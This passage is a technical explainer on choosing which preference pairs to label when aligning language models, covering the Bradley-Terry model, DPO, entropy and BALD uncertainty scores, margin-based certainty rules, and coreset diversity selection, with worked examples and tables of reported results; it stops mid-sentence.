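# Choosing which preferences to label when aligning language models: uncertainty, diversity, gradient-based and curriculum selection

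## What is labelled in preference training, and what can be chosen

In preference training, developers adjust a language model that can already write fluent text so that it gives more of the responses people prefer. To collect the data, they take a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, obtain two responses to it, and ask a judge which is better. The judge may be a person, a strong language model, or a smaller model built to score text. The prompt, the two responses and the verdict together form a preference pair, and training usually takes thousands of these.

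Verdicts are often the expensive part of preference data, especially when only a specialist can give them. Active learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to reduce the number of labels needed. Developers use the partly trained model to work out which examples would teach it most, and label those instead of a random selection. For preference pairs, the usual rule is to label whatever the model is most uncertain about, though researchers have proposed several alternatives. They disagree about whether any of these rules is worth using. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, report matching or beating standard ways of building a dataset with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no gain over random choice. But the two teams were choosing different kinds of things from different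 sources, which may well explain some of their disagreement.

### From a comparison to a trained model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the method that was standard before the one it proposes. A model fine-tuned on good example answers writes two responses to each prompt, and people mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, is trained to score responses in a way that fits these choices. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy, meaning the language model in training, towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from the original fine-tuned model.

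What ties scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the chance that the judge prefers the first response to the second is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The chance that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a chance of 0.50, while the higher-scoring response has a chance of 0.70 when the difference is 0.85 and 0.90 when it is 2.20. Verdicts are therefore partly random, and the same judge may well reverse an earlier answer on a close pair. Some judges do so often. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) asked two OpenAI models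 to judge each of 50 pairs twice. GPT-4's two verdicts matched more than 90% of the time and GPT-3.5's only about 60%, so the team used GPT-4 despite its higher price.

To train the reward model, developers minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ averaged over the preference pairs, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without this separate model. The reinforcement-learning objective, penalty included, has a known best solution:

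$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the policy as it stood before preference training, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, however, so the term cancels in the subtraction, and what remains is a loss that involves only the policy and the reference model:

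$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and $s_\theta(x,y)$ is the implicit reward of a response, which is $\beta$ times the change in the response's log-probability since preference training began. The implicit reward margin of a pair is the difference between the implicit rewards of its two responses.

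Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. The reference model gives the first response a log-probability of −72 and the second −75. After some training, the policy gives them −60 and −85. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 and 0.1 × (−10) = −1.0. The margin is therefore 2.2, and the policy's implied probability that the judge prefers the first response is 90%. The loss on this pair is −log 0.90, about 0.11, if the judge does prefer the first response, and −log 0.10, about 2.3, if the judge prefers the second.

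The update varies in the same way. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient of the loss is weighted by the probability the policy had put on the wrong answer, which here is 0.10 if the judge agrees with the policy and 0.90 if not. The policy can therefore learn almost nothing or a great deal from the same pair. Before labelling, a developer can see the size of the margin but not the judge's verdict, and much of the argument over selection rules is about which verdict to expect.

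### The active-learning loop

*Model-Based Preference Optimization*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Truong, separates two settings for active learning. In the stream-based setting, examples arrive one at a time, and the learner must label each one or lose it. In the pool-based setting, which nearly all work on preference pairs assumes, the learner picks from a large stock of unlabelled items, called the pool. The acquisition function is the rule that scores items, or whole batches of them, to decide which to label. The label budget is the number of labels the developer can afford.

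Muldrew and colleagues describe a version of the loop that later papers often start from. Each round draws a large random sample of prompts, and the current policy writes two responses to each. The acquisition function scores the resulting pairs, and the judge labels the top-scoring batch. The labelled pairs are added to the training set, the policy is retrained, and the loop repeats until the budget runs out. In their experiment on summarising Reddit posts, each round began with 2,048 prompts and ended with 128 labels, so a budget of 512 labels took four rounds.

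At every round they reset the model to its original weights and retrained it on all the labels gathered so far. This wastes computing time, which they justify by assuming that labels cost more than retraining, but it also makes comparisons between acquisition functions cleaner. Oh and colleagues instead keep updating one policy over 625 steps. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) pick the whole batch in advance from fixed predictions, with no retraining during selection. Early labels therefore cannot guide the choice of later ones, but labelling does not have to pause for retraining.

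Before DPO training begins, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward and every margin is zero. A rule that ranks pairs by margin therefore cannot distinguish between them. Muldrew and colleagues indeed saw no discernible difference between their acquisition functions and random choice after the first 128 labels.

### Prompts, responses, pairs and order

In textbook active learning, the items already exist and the learner only chooses which one to label. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, and the responses have to be generated, so selection can happen at several points.

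A developer can choose prompts, responses, or both. In a two-stage variant of their loop, Muldrew and colleagues rank prompts by predictive entropy (how spread out the policy's distribution over responses is) before they form any pairs. Melikidze and colleagues take every prompt as given and choose among responses. They collect responses to each prompt from 30 language models, which allows 435 different pairs, and select one pair per prompt to label. They leave the choice of prompts to future work. Where a prompt comes with only one pair of responses, choosing the prompt also chooses the pair. Oh and colleagues select on both prompts and pairs. Their active method keeps the prompts with the highest entropy and then, among the pairs belonging to those prompts, the ones with the largest implicit reward margins.

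A curriculum, which changes the examples the policy trains on as training proceeds, can reorder a dataset without adding or saving any labels. Much the same is true of filtering a finished dataset. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build such data, notes that selection can happen while the responses are being collected or afterwards. Selecting afterwards may shorten training or remove bad examples. But if the judge has already labelled everything, it saves no labelling money, and its results are only indirect evidence about which labels to buy.

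Ding and colleagues also choose whose preference to ask for, which most of this literature does not. Each item in their pool combines a prompt and its two fixed responses with one persona, a profile standing for an individual, and a query reveals which response that persona prefers. In their main experiments, the labelling budget covers 20% of the comparisons. The other 80% stay in the training set, with a model's predicted probabilities as labels. In most other designs, unchosen items are not used to train the policy.

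### What a label costs and what choosing costs

Two datasets with the same number of preference pairs can require very different numbers of judge assessments. Melikidze and colleagues count how many responses per prompt the judge has to assess under each rule for choosing pairs. Random choice needs two, and the recipe behind UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, needs four. Pairing the best of 30 responses with the worst needs all 30, because the judge has to assess every response to identify those two. Another rule needs none, because it always pairs the output of a large Qwen model with that of a small one from the same family and labels the large model's output as preferred. Over the roughly 60,800 UltraFeedback prompts, judging 2 responses per prompt takes about 122,000 assessments, while judging 30 takes about 1.8 million.

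The label budget leaves out the compute used to generate responses. Even the rules that send only two responses to the judge choose them from 30, and some of the models that wrote them are very large. Melikidze and colleagues say that their method saves labelling but not generation. They also had the judge score every response beforehand so that they could run many comparisons, which means the savings they report are what a user of the method would save, not a reduction in their own labelling.

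Scoring the pool also takes computation, and can take more than it first appears. Muldrew and colleagues present ranking prompts by entropy as a way to filter them before generating the pairs, but they estimate entropy from eight sampled responses per prompt. On the Reddit task, the two-stage variant starts from 8,192 prompts, so it samples about 65,000 responses to allocate 128 labels. Oh and colleagues timed a similar method on a single graphics processor. One full cycle of generating, scoring and updating took 180.93 seconds with active selection, about twenty times the 8.95 seconds it took with random selection. Three minutes of machine time are trivial if they save a physician an afternoon of labelling, but they are hard to justify when the judge is a reward model running on the same machine, as it is in many of these experiments.

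### Whose responses the judge sees

A response is on-policy if it comes from the current policy and off-policy if it comes from anywhere else, such as another model, a human writer or an earlier version of the same policy. Some papers use "on-policy" more broadly. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also includes responses from a recent checkpoint of the policy. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) includes any response whose probability under the reference model exceeds a small threshold, whoever wrote it, which would cover a good deal of text from other models. The strict definition is the useful one for selection because it lets us tell whether the pool changes as the policy learns.

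In offline training, the dataset is complete before training starts. In online training, the policy generates new responses during training and the judge labels them. Iterative training is a coarser form of online training. *MaPPO* (2025) describes a procedure that splits the prompts into $K$ equal parts. For each part, the frozen policy generates responses, a reward model ranks them, and the policy is then trained on the resulting pairs. The updated policy responds to the next part.

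The original DPO is offline. Its pairs come from the reference model, so they are on-policy at the first update and become slightly less so with each later one. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that DPO does not depend on how the responses were generated, so they can even come from another model. The argument for generating new responses during training is that each batch of labels improves the policy, and *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) argues that sampling from the improved policy makes the next batch more informative. The drawback is having to query a judge throughout training. One compromise is to generate a single on-policy batch before training and mix it with existing off-policy data.

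These distinctions separate the two studies that seemed to contradict each other. Melikidze and colleagues gather labels in rounds of 64 prompts and update their scoring model after each round, but the responses come from 30 existing models, ranging from half a billion to 671 billion parameters, and never from the policy being trained. Their loop is therefore active but off-policy. Oh and colleagues draw every candidate from the current policy, so their pool contains only one model's attempts at each prompt and gives a selection rule far less variety to exploit. Muldrew and colleagues fall between the two, because each new pair is on-policy when the judge labels it but stays in the training set after the policy has changed.

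### A pool of six prompts

A small invented example has a pool of six prompts, each with one pair of responses, and a budget of three labels.

| Prompt | Position | Predictive entropy | Chance that the first response wins | Feature difference (first minus second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.1 | 0.52 | (2, 0.08) |
| B | 1 | 2.0 | 0.55 | (2, 0.20) |
| C | 2 | 1.9 | 0.50 | (2.1, 0) |
| D | 10 | 1.2 | 0.70 | (−1, 0.85) |
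| E | 11 | 1.1 | 0.90 | (−1, 2.20) |
| F | 30 | 1.5 | 0.60 | (−3, 0.41) |

Position shows how similar the prompts are, with similar prompts placed close together on a line. A, B and C are nearly the same request, D and E are similar to each other, and F is unlike anything else in the pool. Entropy is calculated for each prompt and the predicted chance for each pair, and one can change without the other.

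For the last column, we assume that two numbers, called features, describe each response and that the reward is their weighted sum, with weights (0, 1). For D the difference in reward is 0 × (−1) + 1 × 0.85 = 0.85, which gives a probability of 0.70 under the Bradley-Terry formula. For E the difference is 2.20, the same as in the worked example above. The first feature has a weight of zero, so it does not affect the predictions, even though the pairs differ on it a good deal.

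Three labels can go to twenty different triples of prompts, and different rules will choose different triples.

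## Uncertainty: entropy, preference certainty and disagreement

On the six-prompt pool, a rule that labels the prompts with the highest predictive entropy uses all three labels on A, B and C, which are nearly the same request. A rule that labels the prompts whose predicted chances are closest to one half picks the same three. The two rules agree here by coincidence, because entropy measures how varied the policy's responses to a prompt are, while the predicted chance concerns which of two particular responses a judge would choose. Whether the model would learn anything from the judge's choice depends on a third quantity, epistemic uncertainty, which is the part of a model's uncertainty that more labels would reduce.

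### Three quantities with one name

Predictive entropy is a property of a prompt:

$$H(x) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta\big(y^{(m)} \mid x\big).$$

The exact value would require a sum over every possible response, so developers draw $M$ responses from the policy and average their negative log-probabilities. The log-probability of a response is itself a sum over its tokens, the words and word fragments from which the model builds text. If four sampled responses have log-probabilities of −40, −55, −48 and −61, the estimate is 51 nats. (The nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms, and a fair coin toss has 0.69 of them.)

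Uncertainty about the winner is a property of a pair. If the model gives the first response a chance $p$ of winning, the entropy of the verdict is

$$h(p) = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The entropy reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats at $p = 0.50$ and falls to 0.61 at 0.70 and 0.33 at 0.90. Under DPO, $p$ depends only on the implicit reward margin, so ranking pairs from highest to lowest entropy is the same as ranking them from smallest to largest absolute margin.

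Estimating epistemic uncertainty requires more than one model. Suppose several models fit the existing labels about equally well. If they make different predictions for a new pair, its label will support some models over others. If they all give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, the label will not favour any of them, however uncertain each one is. The preference may really be evenly split, because the responses are equally good or because the judge is inconsistent, and collecting the label does not change that.

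### The information gained from a label

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, turned this idea into a score, which they named BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. For a preference pair it is

$$I = h\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta]\big) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[h(p_\theta)\big],$$

where $p_\theta$ is the prediction of one plausible model and the expectation runs over all of them, weighted by how credible each is. The first term is the entropy of the average prediction. The second is the average entropy of the separate predictions, which is the part that each model attributes to noise. With two equally credible models, the sums are short:

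| Prediction of model 1 | Prediction of model 2 | Average | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | Information gained (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.514 | 0.386 | 0.128 |

The first three pairs have the same average, so a rule based only on the average cannot distinguish between them, although a label on the first gives no information and one on the third gives about 0.37 nats. A label on the last pair gives six times as much information as one on the second, but the same rule would rank the last pair below the other three because its average looks like a fairly safe prediction.

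The 0.37 nats can also be calculated from the uncertainty about which model is right. Before the label, each model has a credibility of one half, which gives 0.693 nats of uncertainty. If the first response wins, Bayes' rule raises the credibility of the model that predicted 0.90 to nine in ten, leaving 0.325 nats. If the second response wins, the other model's credibility rises to nine in ten instead, so the label removes 0.368 nats either way. Houlsby and colleagues set out to maximise this drop in uncertainty about the model. Computing it directly means repeating the Bayesian update for every candidate pair and every possible verdict, or 4,096 times for a pool of 2,048 pairs. The version in the formula takes far less computation because it uses only the current models' predictions.

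Houlsby and colleagues also explain when plain entropy is enough. If every item is equally noisy, as in some regression problems, the second term is constant and can be dropped. Preference labels are noisier for close pairs than for lopsided ones, so the second term varies. In classification, a rule that uses only the first term can therefore keep selecting items near the decision boundary or in regions where the labels are mostly noise.

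They worked with Gaussian processes, statistical models that define a distribution over possible functions, and showed that handling preference pairs requires only a change of inputs. A policy trained with DPO gives only one probability per pair, so the other plausible models must be obtained separately. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) obtains them with dropout masks, which switch off different random parts of the same network. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) uses an epistemic reward model, which represents uncertainty about its own scores, together with Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible model at random and acts on its predictions. Both methods are approximations, and variants of one network may well share its mistakes. When they agree on a wrong answer, the score is near zero and the rule skips the pair.

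BALD would have another problem even with a perfect set of models. It measures information about a model's parameters, which, as *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out, need not improve the predictions anyone cares about. BALD might give a high score to a label that settles how the judge ranks two styles of legal citation, though few users will ever ask for a legal citation. Avoiding this requires specifying in advance which prompts matter, and BALD doesn't use that information.

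### Where high entropy misleads

Entropy is much easier to compute than disagreement, since one policy is enough. Its weakness shows in a few simple cases.

Ranking prompts by the entropy of the policy's responses can favor prompts whose labels are less useful. Suppose a policy asked for a poem about the sea is equally likely to produce any of a thousand poems. The entropy is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, but all the poems may be good, in which case a preference between two of them mostly records one judge's taste. Suppose the same policy is split evenly between two short answers to a factual question, one of them false. The entropy is only 0.69 nats, but a label comparing the two answers would help correct an error that appears in half of the policy's responses. An entropy ranking would put the poem prompt well ahead of the factual question. It would also favor a question that the policy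 always answers correctly but in a thousand equally likely wordings.

Length also distorts the ranking, because the usual estimate adds up log-probabilities over the whole response and so ranks prompts that call for long answers higher. At 0.5 nats per token, a prompt that draws 200-token responses has an entropy of 100 nats and one that draws 50-token responses has 25, although the policy is equally uncertain about each token. Dividing by the number of tokens makes the two prompts equal, but it lowers the rank of prompts whose uncertainty is concentrated in a few tokens. If a 200-token answer is fixed except for one figure with two equally likely values, its entropy per token is about 0.003 nats, and the prompt drops to the bottom of the list.

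Summaries of Reddit posts are all short, so length can have little effect on the ranking. Solutions to mathematics problems vary much more in length, so an entropy rule may partly be choosing problems with long solutions. For these problems, a developer can ignore the wording and count final answers. If six of eight sampled solutions end in the same number, the policy's uncertainty about the answer is fairly low, even if the working is worded differently each time.

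### Entropy first, then certainty

Muldrew and colleagues use entropy as a first filter and accept that it cannot do the whole job, because it carries no information about what the judge prefers. Their second score, preference certainty, is the size of the implicit reward margin. On the Reddit task, each round of the combined method chooses its pairs as follows:

1. Draw 8,192 prompts at random and estimate the entropy of each.
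2. Keep the 2,048 prompts with the highest entropy.
3. Generate a pair of responses to each and compute its preference certainty.
4. Send the 128 pairs with the highest certainty to the judge.

They compared this with random choice and with each score on its own, using two tasks. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters received the first 8 to 16 tokens of a review and had to continue it in a positive tone. On TLDR, the Reddit task, a Pythia model with 805 million parameters wrote the summaries. GPT-4 supplied the labels and also judged the trained policies on 1,024 test prompts, against the untrained model's output for IMDB and against human summaries for TLDR. The team repeated every experiment with nine random seeds. The win rates, in per cent, were:

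| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Certainty | Entropy, then certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 128 | 67 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| IMDB | 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| IMDB | 512 | 84 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| IMDB | 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| TLDR | 128 | 51 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
| TLDR | 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| TLDR | 384 | 55 | 56 | 58 | 59 |
| TLDR | 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

Muldrew and colleagues summarise this as an average improvement of 1 to 6 points for certainty over random choice and entropy. The six-point gain, on IMDB with 256 labels, is more than six times its standard error and is hard to attribute to chance. On TLDR, the four-point gain with 512 labels is about two and a half standard errors, and the one-point gain with 256 is well within the noise. Certainty did slightly better on TLDR with 384 labels than random choice did with 512. On IMDB, it needed 512 labels to come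 within a point of random choice with 768.

Selecting by entropy alone was never more than two points better than random choice, and on IMDB with 256 labels it was two points worse. Combining entropy with preference certainty helped on IMDB at the larger label budgets but not consistently on TLDR, and the team recommends certainty alone as the simpler option.

These models are small by current standards, and continuing a review positively is an easy preference to learn. GPT-4 provided both the training labels and the final scores, so a policy that had learned one of its quirks would score higher for it. This applies equally to random choice, so it should not favour any one rule.

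### Largest margins or smallest

Later papers describe this method in opposite ways. Muldrew and colleagues, who introduced it, define the score as the margin and give priority to pairs with *higher* differences. Oh and colleagues, whose test found almost no gain over random choice, also choose the pairs with the largest margins. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) chooses those with the smallest and describes them as the cases where the model is most uncertain about the order. The confusion is understandable, since active learning normally means labelling what the model is unsure of, and this rule does the reverse.

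On the pool of six, the certainty rule and the reversed rule select no prompts in common. The certainty rule picks E, D and F, with margins of 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41, while the reversed rule picks C, A and B. If an entropy filter first keeps the four prompts with the highest entropy (A, B, C and F), the certainty rule then picks F, B and A, so the selection again includes two of the near-duplicates.

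The case for large margins is that a DPO update is largest when the policy is confident and the judge disagrees. Muldrew and colleagues argue that the policy is often wrong early in training, so selecting its most confident predictions should turn up many of these mistakes. They checked this after the experiments by grouping the labelled pairs by predicted probability and by whether GPT-4 had agreed with the policy. Random selection produced a fairly even spread, while selecting by certainty yielded many pairs on which the policy had been confidently wrong.

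However, this argument holds only if the policy is wrong very often. At a margin of 2.20, the update has a weight of 0.10 if the verdict agrees with the policy and 0.90 if it disagrees. If the policy is right nine times in ten, as its confidence implies, the average weight is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.18. A pair with no margin has a weight of 0.50 whatever the verdict. The confident pairs reach that average only if the policy is wrong on half of them, no better than guessing. Such a high error rate is plausible after 128 labels but much less so after several thousand.

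The argument also does not quite match the main experiment. The team reset the policy to its original weights before each round of training, so every margin returned to zero and every pair started with equal weight in the update, including pairs on which the previous policy was confidently wrong. Those pairs may still be valuable because they reveal errors that the earlier labels led the policy to make, but not because they produce a larger first update. The argument fits better with a smaller experiment on IMDB, in which the team kept the policy's weights and took a single training step on each new batch. Certainty clearly beat random choice there as well, though with three seeds instead of nine.

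An outside test gives some support to the idea that the benefit fades. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) compared the rule with random choice while testing a competing method of their own. They labelled 50 pairs per round from a pool of 3,000, with a reward model as the judge. The certainty rule did well on Gemma-2B. On Llama-2-7B it started well on both tasks but fell below random choice in later rounds. They suggest that a large margin often marks a mistake early on, but later mostly marks a pair that the policy already ranks correctly and has little left to learn from. The shrinking gains on IMDB (six points, then three, then two) fit this explanation, but the gains on TLDR don't, since they grew from one point to four. TLDR is a harder task, though, and 512 labels may be too few for the decline to begin there.

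*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) describes a version of DPO that skips the labeling request when the model is very confident about a pair and uses the model's own prediction as the label. If that prediction is wrong, the policy trains on its own mistake, which is the kind of mistake the certainty rule uses a judge to find.

### Testing the reversed rule on reasoning problems

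Xu and colleagues compared random choice, entropy, the smallest-margin rule and a combination of entropy and smallest margin on three sets of problems: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and the physics part of WebInstruct. They trained Llama3-8B and Qwen3-4B for four rounds with 300 labels each. The judge was GPT-5, which could see the correct answers. They scored the trained policies by whether the final answer was right, so the result does not depend on a judge's taste as a win rate does. The table gives percentage accuracy after the fourth round.

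| Model and problems | Before training | Random | Entropy | Smallest margin | Entropy, then smallest margin | CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 23.5 | 34.6 | 36.6 | 37.3 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama3-8B, MATH | 4.6 | 12.1 | 12.9 | 11.1 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Llama3-8B, WebInstruct | 7.7 | 9.6 | 10.1 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 88.4 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
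| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, WebInstruct | 35.9 | 44.1 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 52.5 | 54.0 |

Averaged over the six rows, selecting by entropy beats random choice by 1.1 points, selecting by smallest margin beats it by 2.3, and the combination beats it by 3.3. Most of this gain comes from WebInstruct, whose test set has only 156 problems. The largest gain in the table for an uncertainty rule, 8.4 points for Qwen3-4B, means 13 more problems solved. On MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, none of the three rules differs from random choice by more than about a point.

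The first round gives a rough idea of how much of this is noise, because if every margin starts at zero, the smallest-margin rule has nothing to rank by. After that round, the rule was still 3.6 points ahead of random choice on WebInstruct with Qwen3-4B, and about 2 points ahead in three of the other five comparisons. By the fourth round, its lead had grown to 7.1 points in that WebInstruct comparison but shrunk to half a point on GSM8K with the same model. The WebInstruct results may reflect a real effect, but gaps of 2 or 3 points elsewhere in the table mean little.

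CoAct trains on about 870 to 1,800 pairs per round, against 300 for the other rules, so the last column is not a fair comparison of selection rules. For each problem, CoAct samples eight solutions and pairs one that has the most common final answer, marked as preferred, with one that has the least common. It sends 300 pairs for labelling. Half come from the problems where the policy is least consistent, and half from problems where the policy is consistent but which lie far, in the model's internal representation, from those it has already ranked correctly. The extra pairs are the remaining consistent ones, which keep the policy's own labels, and pairs from new problems that the model writes for itself.

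Xu and colleagues also ran CoAct with Llama3-8B using only the labels it had requested. It scored 36.4 on GSM8K, 12.0 on MATH and 13.5 on WebInstruct, below the combination of entropy and smallest margin on all three and no better than random choice on MATH. CoAct's lead therefore seems to come from the additional data rather than from a better choice of what to label.

One part of its selection rule does work as intended. Among the problems that the policy answered consistently, those furthest from earlier successes had the wrong response marked as preferred in 83% of cases on GSM8K, 87% on MATH and 84% on WebInstruct, compared with 70 to 74% for the least consistent of the same problems. The original certainty rule was meant to find confident mistakes, and selecting by distance from past successes is a good way to find them on these problems, but finding more of them did not by itself produce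 a better policy.

### Repeats within a batch

All of these scores, including information gain, rate each item separately, so the whole budget can go to A, B and C. Houlsby and colleagues largely avoid this problem by choosing one label at a time and updating the model before choosing the next. Retraining a language model after every label is impractical, so developers score the pool once and buy labels for the top hundred or so items.

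Suppose A and B are so alike that each model from the earlier table makes the same prediction for both, 0.10 for one model and 0.90 for the other. A label on A is worth 0.37 nats. That label raises one model's credibility to 0.9, moves the average prediction for B to 0.82 or 0.18, and reduces the value of a label on B to 0.15 nats. A ranking computed beforehand still scores B at 0.37, and would give a hundred more copies the same score. BAL-PM, a Bayesian method for choosing preference pairs, adds a term for variety among prompts for this reason.

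## Diversity: coreset selection of prompts and responses

A developer can keep near-duplicates out of a batch without estimating uncertainty. Coreset selection uses only the distances between items in the pool, and chooses a small set so that every item lies near a chosen one. On the six-prompt pool, it would not use all three labels on A, B and C. Which prompts it would choose instead depends on how the developer measures distance, which is harder to decide for preference pairs than for the images on which researchers first tested the method.

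### Covering the pool

Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, treat the choice of a batch as the k-center problem. With a budget of $b$ labels, the developer looks for the set $S$ that achieves

$$\min_{|S| \le b}\ \max_{i}\ \min_{j \in S}\ \Delta(x_i, x_j),$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between two items. The inner minimum is the distance from an item to the nearest chosen one. The maximum over the pool is the covering radius, which is how far the worst-served item lies from any label.

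Finding the best set exactly is impractical for large pools, so most developers use a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the item farthest from its nearest chosen item. If we measure distance by the prompt positions and start from A, the first prompt added is F, which is 30 away. The next is E, which is 11 from A and 19 from F. With A, F and E chosen, the covering radius is 2, the distance from C to its nearest chosen prompt. The radius is 28 for the entropy rule's choice of A, B and C, and 10 for the certainty rule's choice of D, E and F.

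Choosing B, F and either D or E as centers gives the best possible radius, 1. The greedy algorithm's radius is never more than twice the best, and here it is exactly twice. To see why the guarantee holds, suppose greedy has chosen three items and a fourth is still at least $r$ from each of them. Greedy always takes the farthest item, so all four must be at least $r$ apart. Any other three centers must serve two of these four items from the same center, which cannot be closer than $r/2$ to both. In the example, A and C are 2 apart and B is halfway between them.

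Random selection is a strong baseline on a pool this small. Six of the twenty possible triples have a radius of 2 or less, so random selection matches greedy selection 30% of the time.

Sener and Savarese justify the covering radius with a theorem. If the labelled set covers the pool with radius $\delta$, and the model has zero loss on every labelled item, then with probability at least $1-\gamma$ its average loss over the whole pool is at most

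$$\delta\,(\lambda^l + \lambda^\mu L C) + \sqrt{\frac{L^2 \log(1/\gamma)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\lambda^l$ and $\lambda^\mu$ limit how quickly the loss and the label probabilities can change from one item to its neighbors, $L$ is the largest possible loss, $C$ is the number of classes and $n$ is the size of the pool. The number of labels does not appear in the bound, so a label improves the bound only if it shrinks the radius, which a second label next to A would not do.

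Both assumptions, that the model fits its training labels perfectly and that neighboring items have similar labels, are shakier for preference data. If a judge often reverses its own verdicts, a model can fit the labels perfectly only by fitting the noise. Neighboring prompts may come with quite different pairs of responses, so their labels may differ.

On three image datasets, the rule beat random choice and every other method in the comparison. Uncertainty rules did worse than random choice when they picked large batches, even a version that used the true labels to pick the images with the highest actual loss. Sener and Savarese attribute this to near-duplicates within the batch.

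*Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?* (2026), a later audit, is less favorable. It counts the computing time each selection method itself uses. A simple strategy such as class-balanced random sampling did best at all sixteen compute levels on two image datasets. But the audit concerns computation, so a method that does poorly in it could still save money where labels are the main expense.

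### Outliers and dense regions

Starting from A, greedy selection picks F first. F might be a rare but legitimate request, or it might be a garbled string that no user will send again. Distance alone cannot distinguish these cases, and either way a label on F probably gives little information about the other five prompts. Sener and Savarese let their method leave some outliers uncovered, but only one item in 10,000, which rounds down to none in a pool of 2,048 prompts.

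*Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues, 2022) introduces ProbCover, which fixes the radius $\delta$ and covers as much of the pool as it can, rather than covering the whole pool with the smallest radius. At each step it picks the item with the most uncovered items within $\delta$ of it, then marks those items as covered. This greedy procedure achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

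With $\delta = 1$, ProbCover first labels B, which covers A, B and C. It then labels D or E, either of which covers both. Its third label goes to F, the only prompt still uncovered. With only two labels, ProbCover covers five of the six prompts, while greedy k-center starting from A labels A and F and leaves D and E at least 10 away from any labeled prompt. If the pool also contained prompts at positions 20 and 21, ProbCover would choose one of them third instead of F, while greedy k-center would still choose A, F and E.

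Yehuda and colleagues derive the method from a bound on the error of a classifier that gives each item the label of its nearest labelled neighbor:

$$\text{error} \le \big(1 - P(\text{covered})\big) + \big(1 - \pi(\delta)\big).$$

The purity $\pi(\delta)$ is the share of items that have the same label as all their neighbors within $\delta$. A larger radius covers more of the pool but lowers the purity. When labels are plentiful, a developer can cover the whole pool and minimize the radius, which is the k-center problem. When labels are scarce, covering the whole pool requires a radius so large that the bound is useless. In an example from Yehuda and colleagues with five labels for 600 points, k-center selects only outliers. In their image experiments, with budgets close to the number of classes, ProbCover clearly outperformed the alternatives. Sener and Savarese found that choosing cluster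 centers worked poorly, but they started from a random labelled set, which had probably already covered the dense regions.

Setting $\delta$ for preference data would need a new method. Yehuda and colleagues estimate purity by grouping the images into as many clusters as there are classes, then set $\delta$ to the largest radius at which 95% of neighborhoods stay within one cluster. Preference pairs have no such classes, and neighboring pairs can't usefully share the label "the first response wins" because the order of the responses is arbitrary.

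Facility location is a gentler remedy, because it adds up how well the chosen set represents each item instead of looking only at the worst case. It maximises

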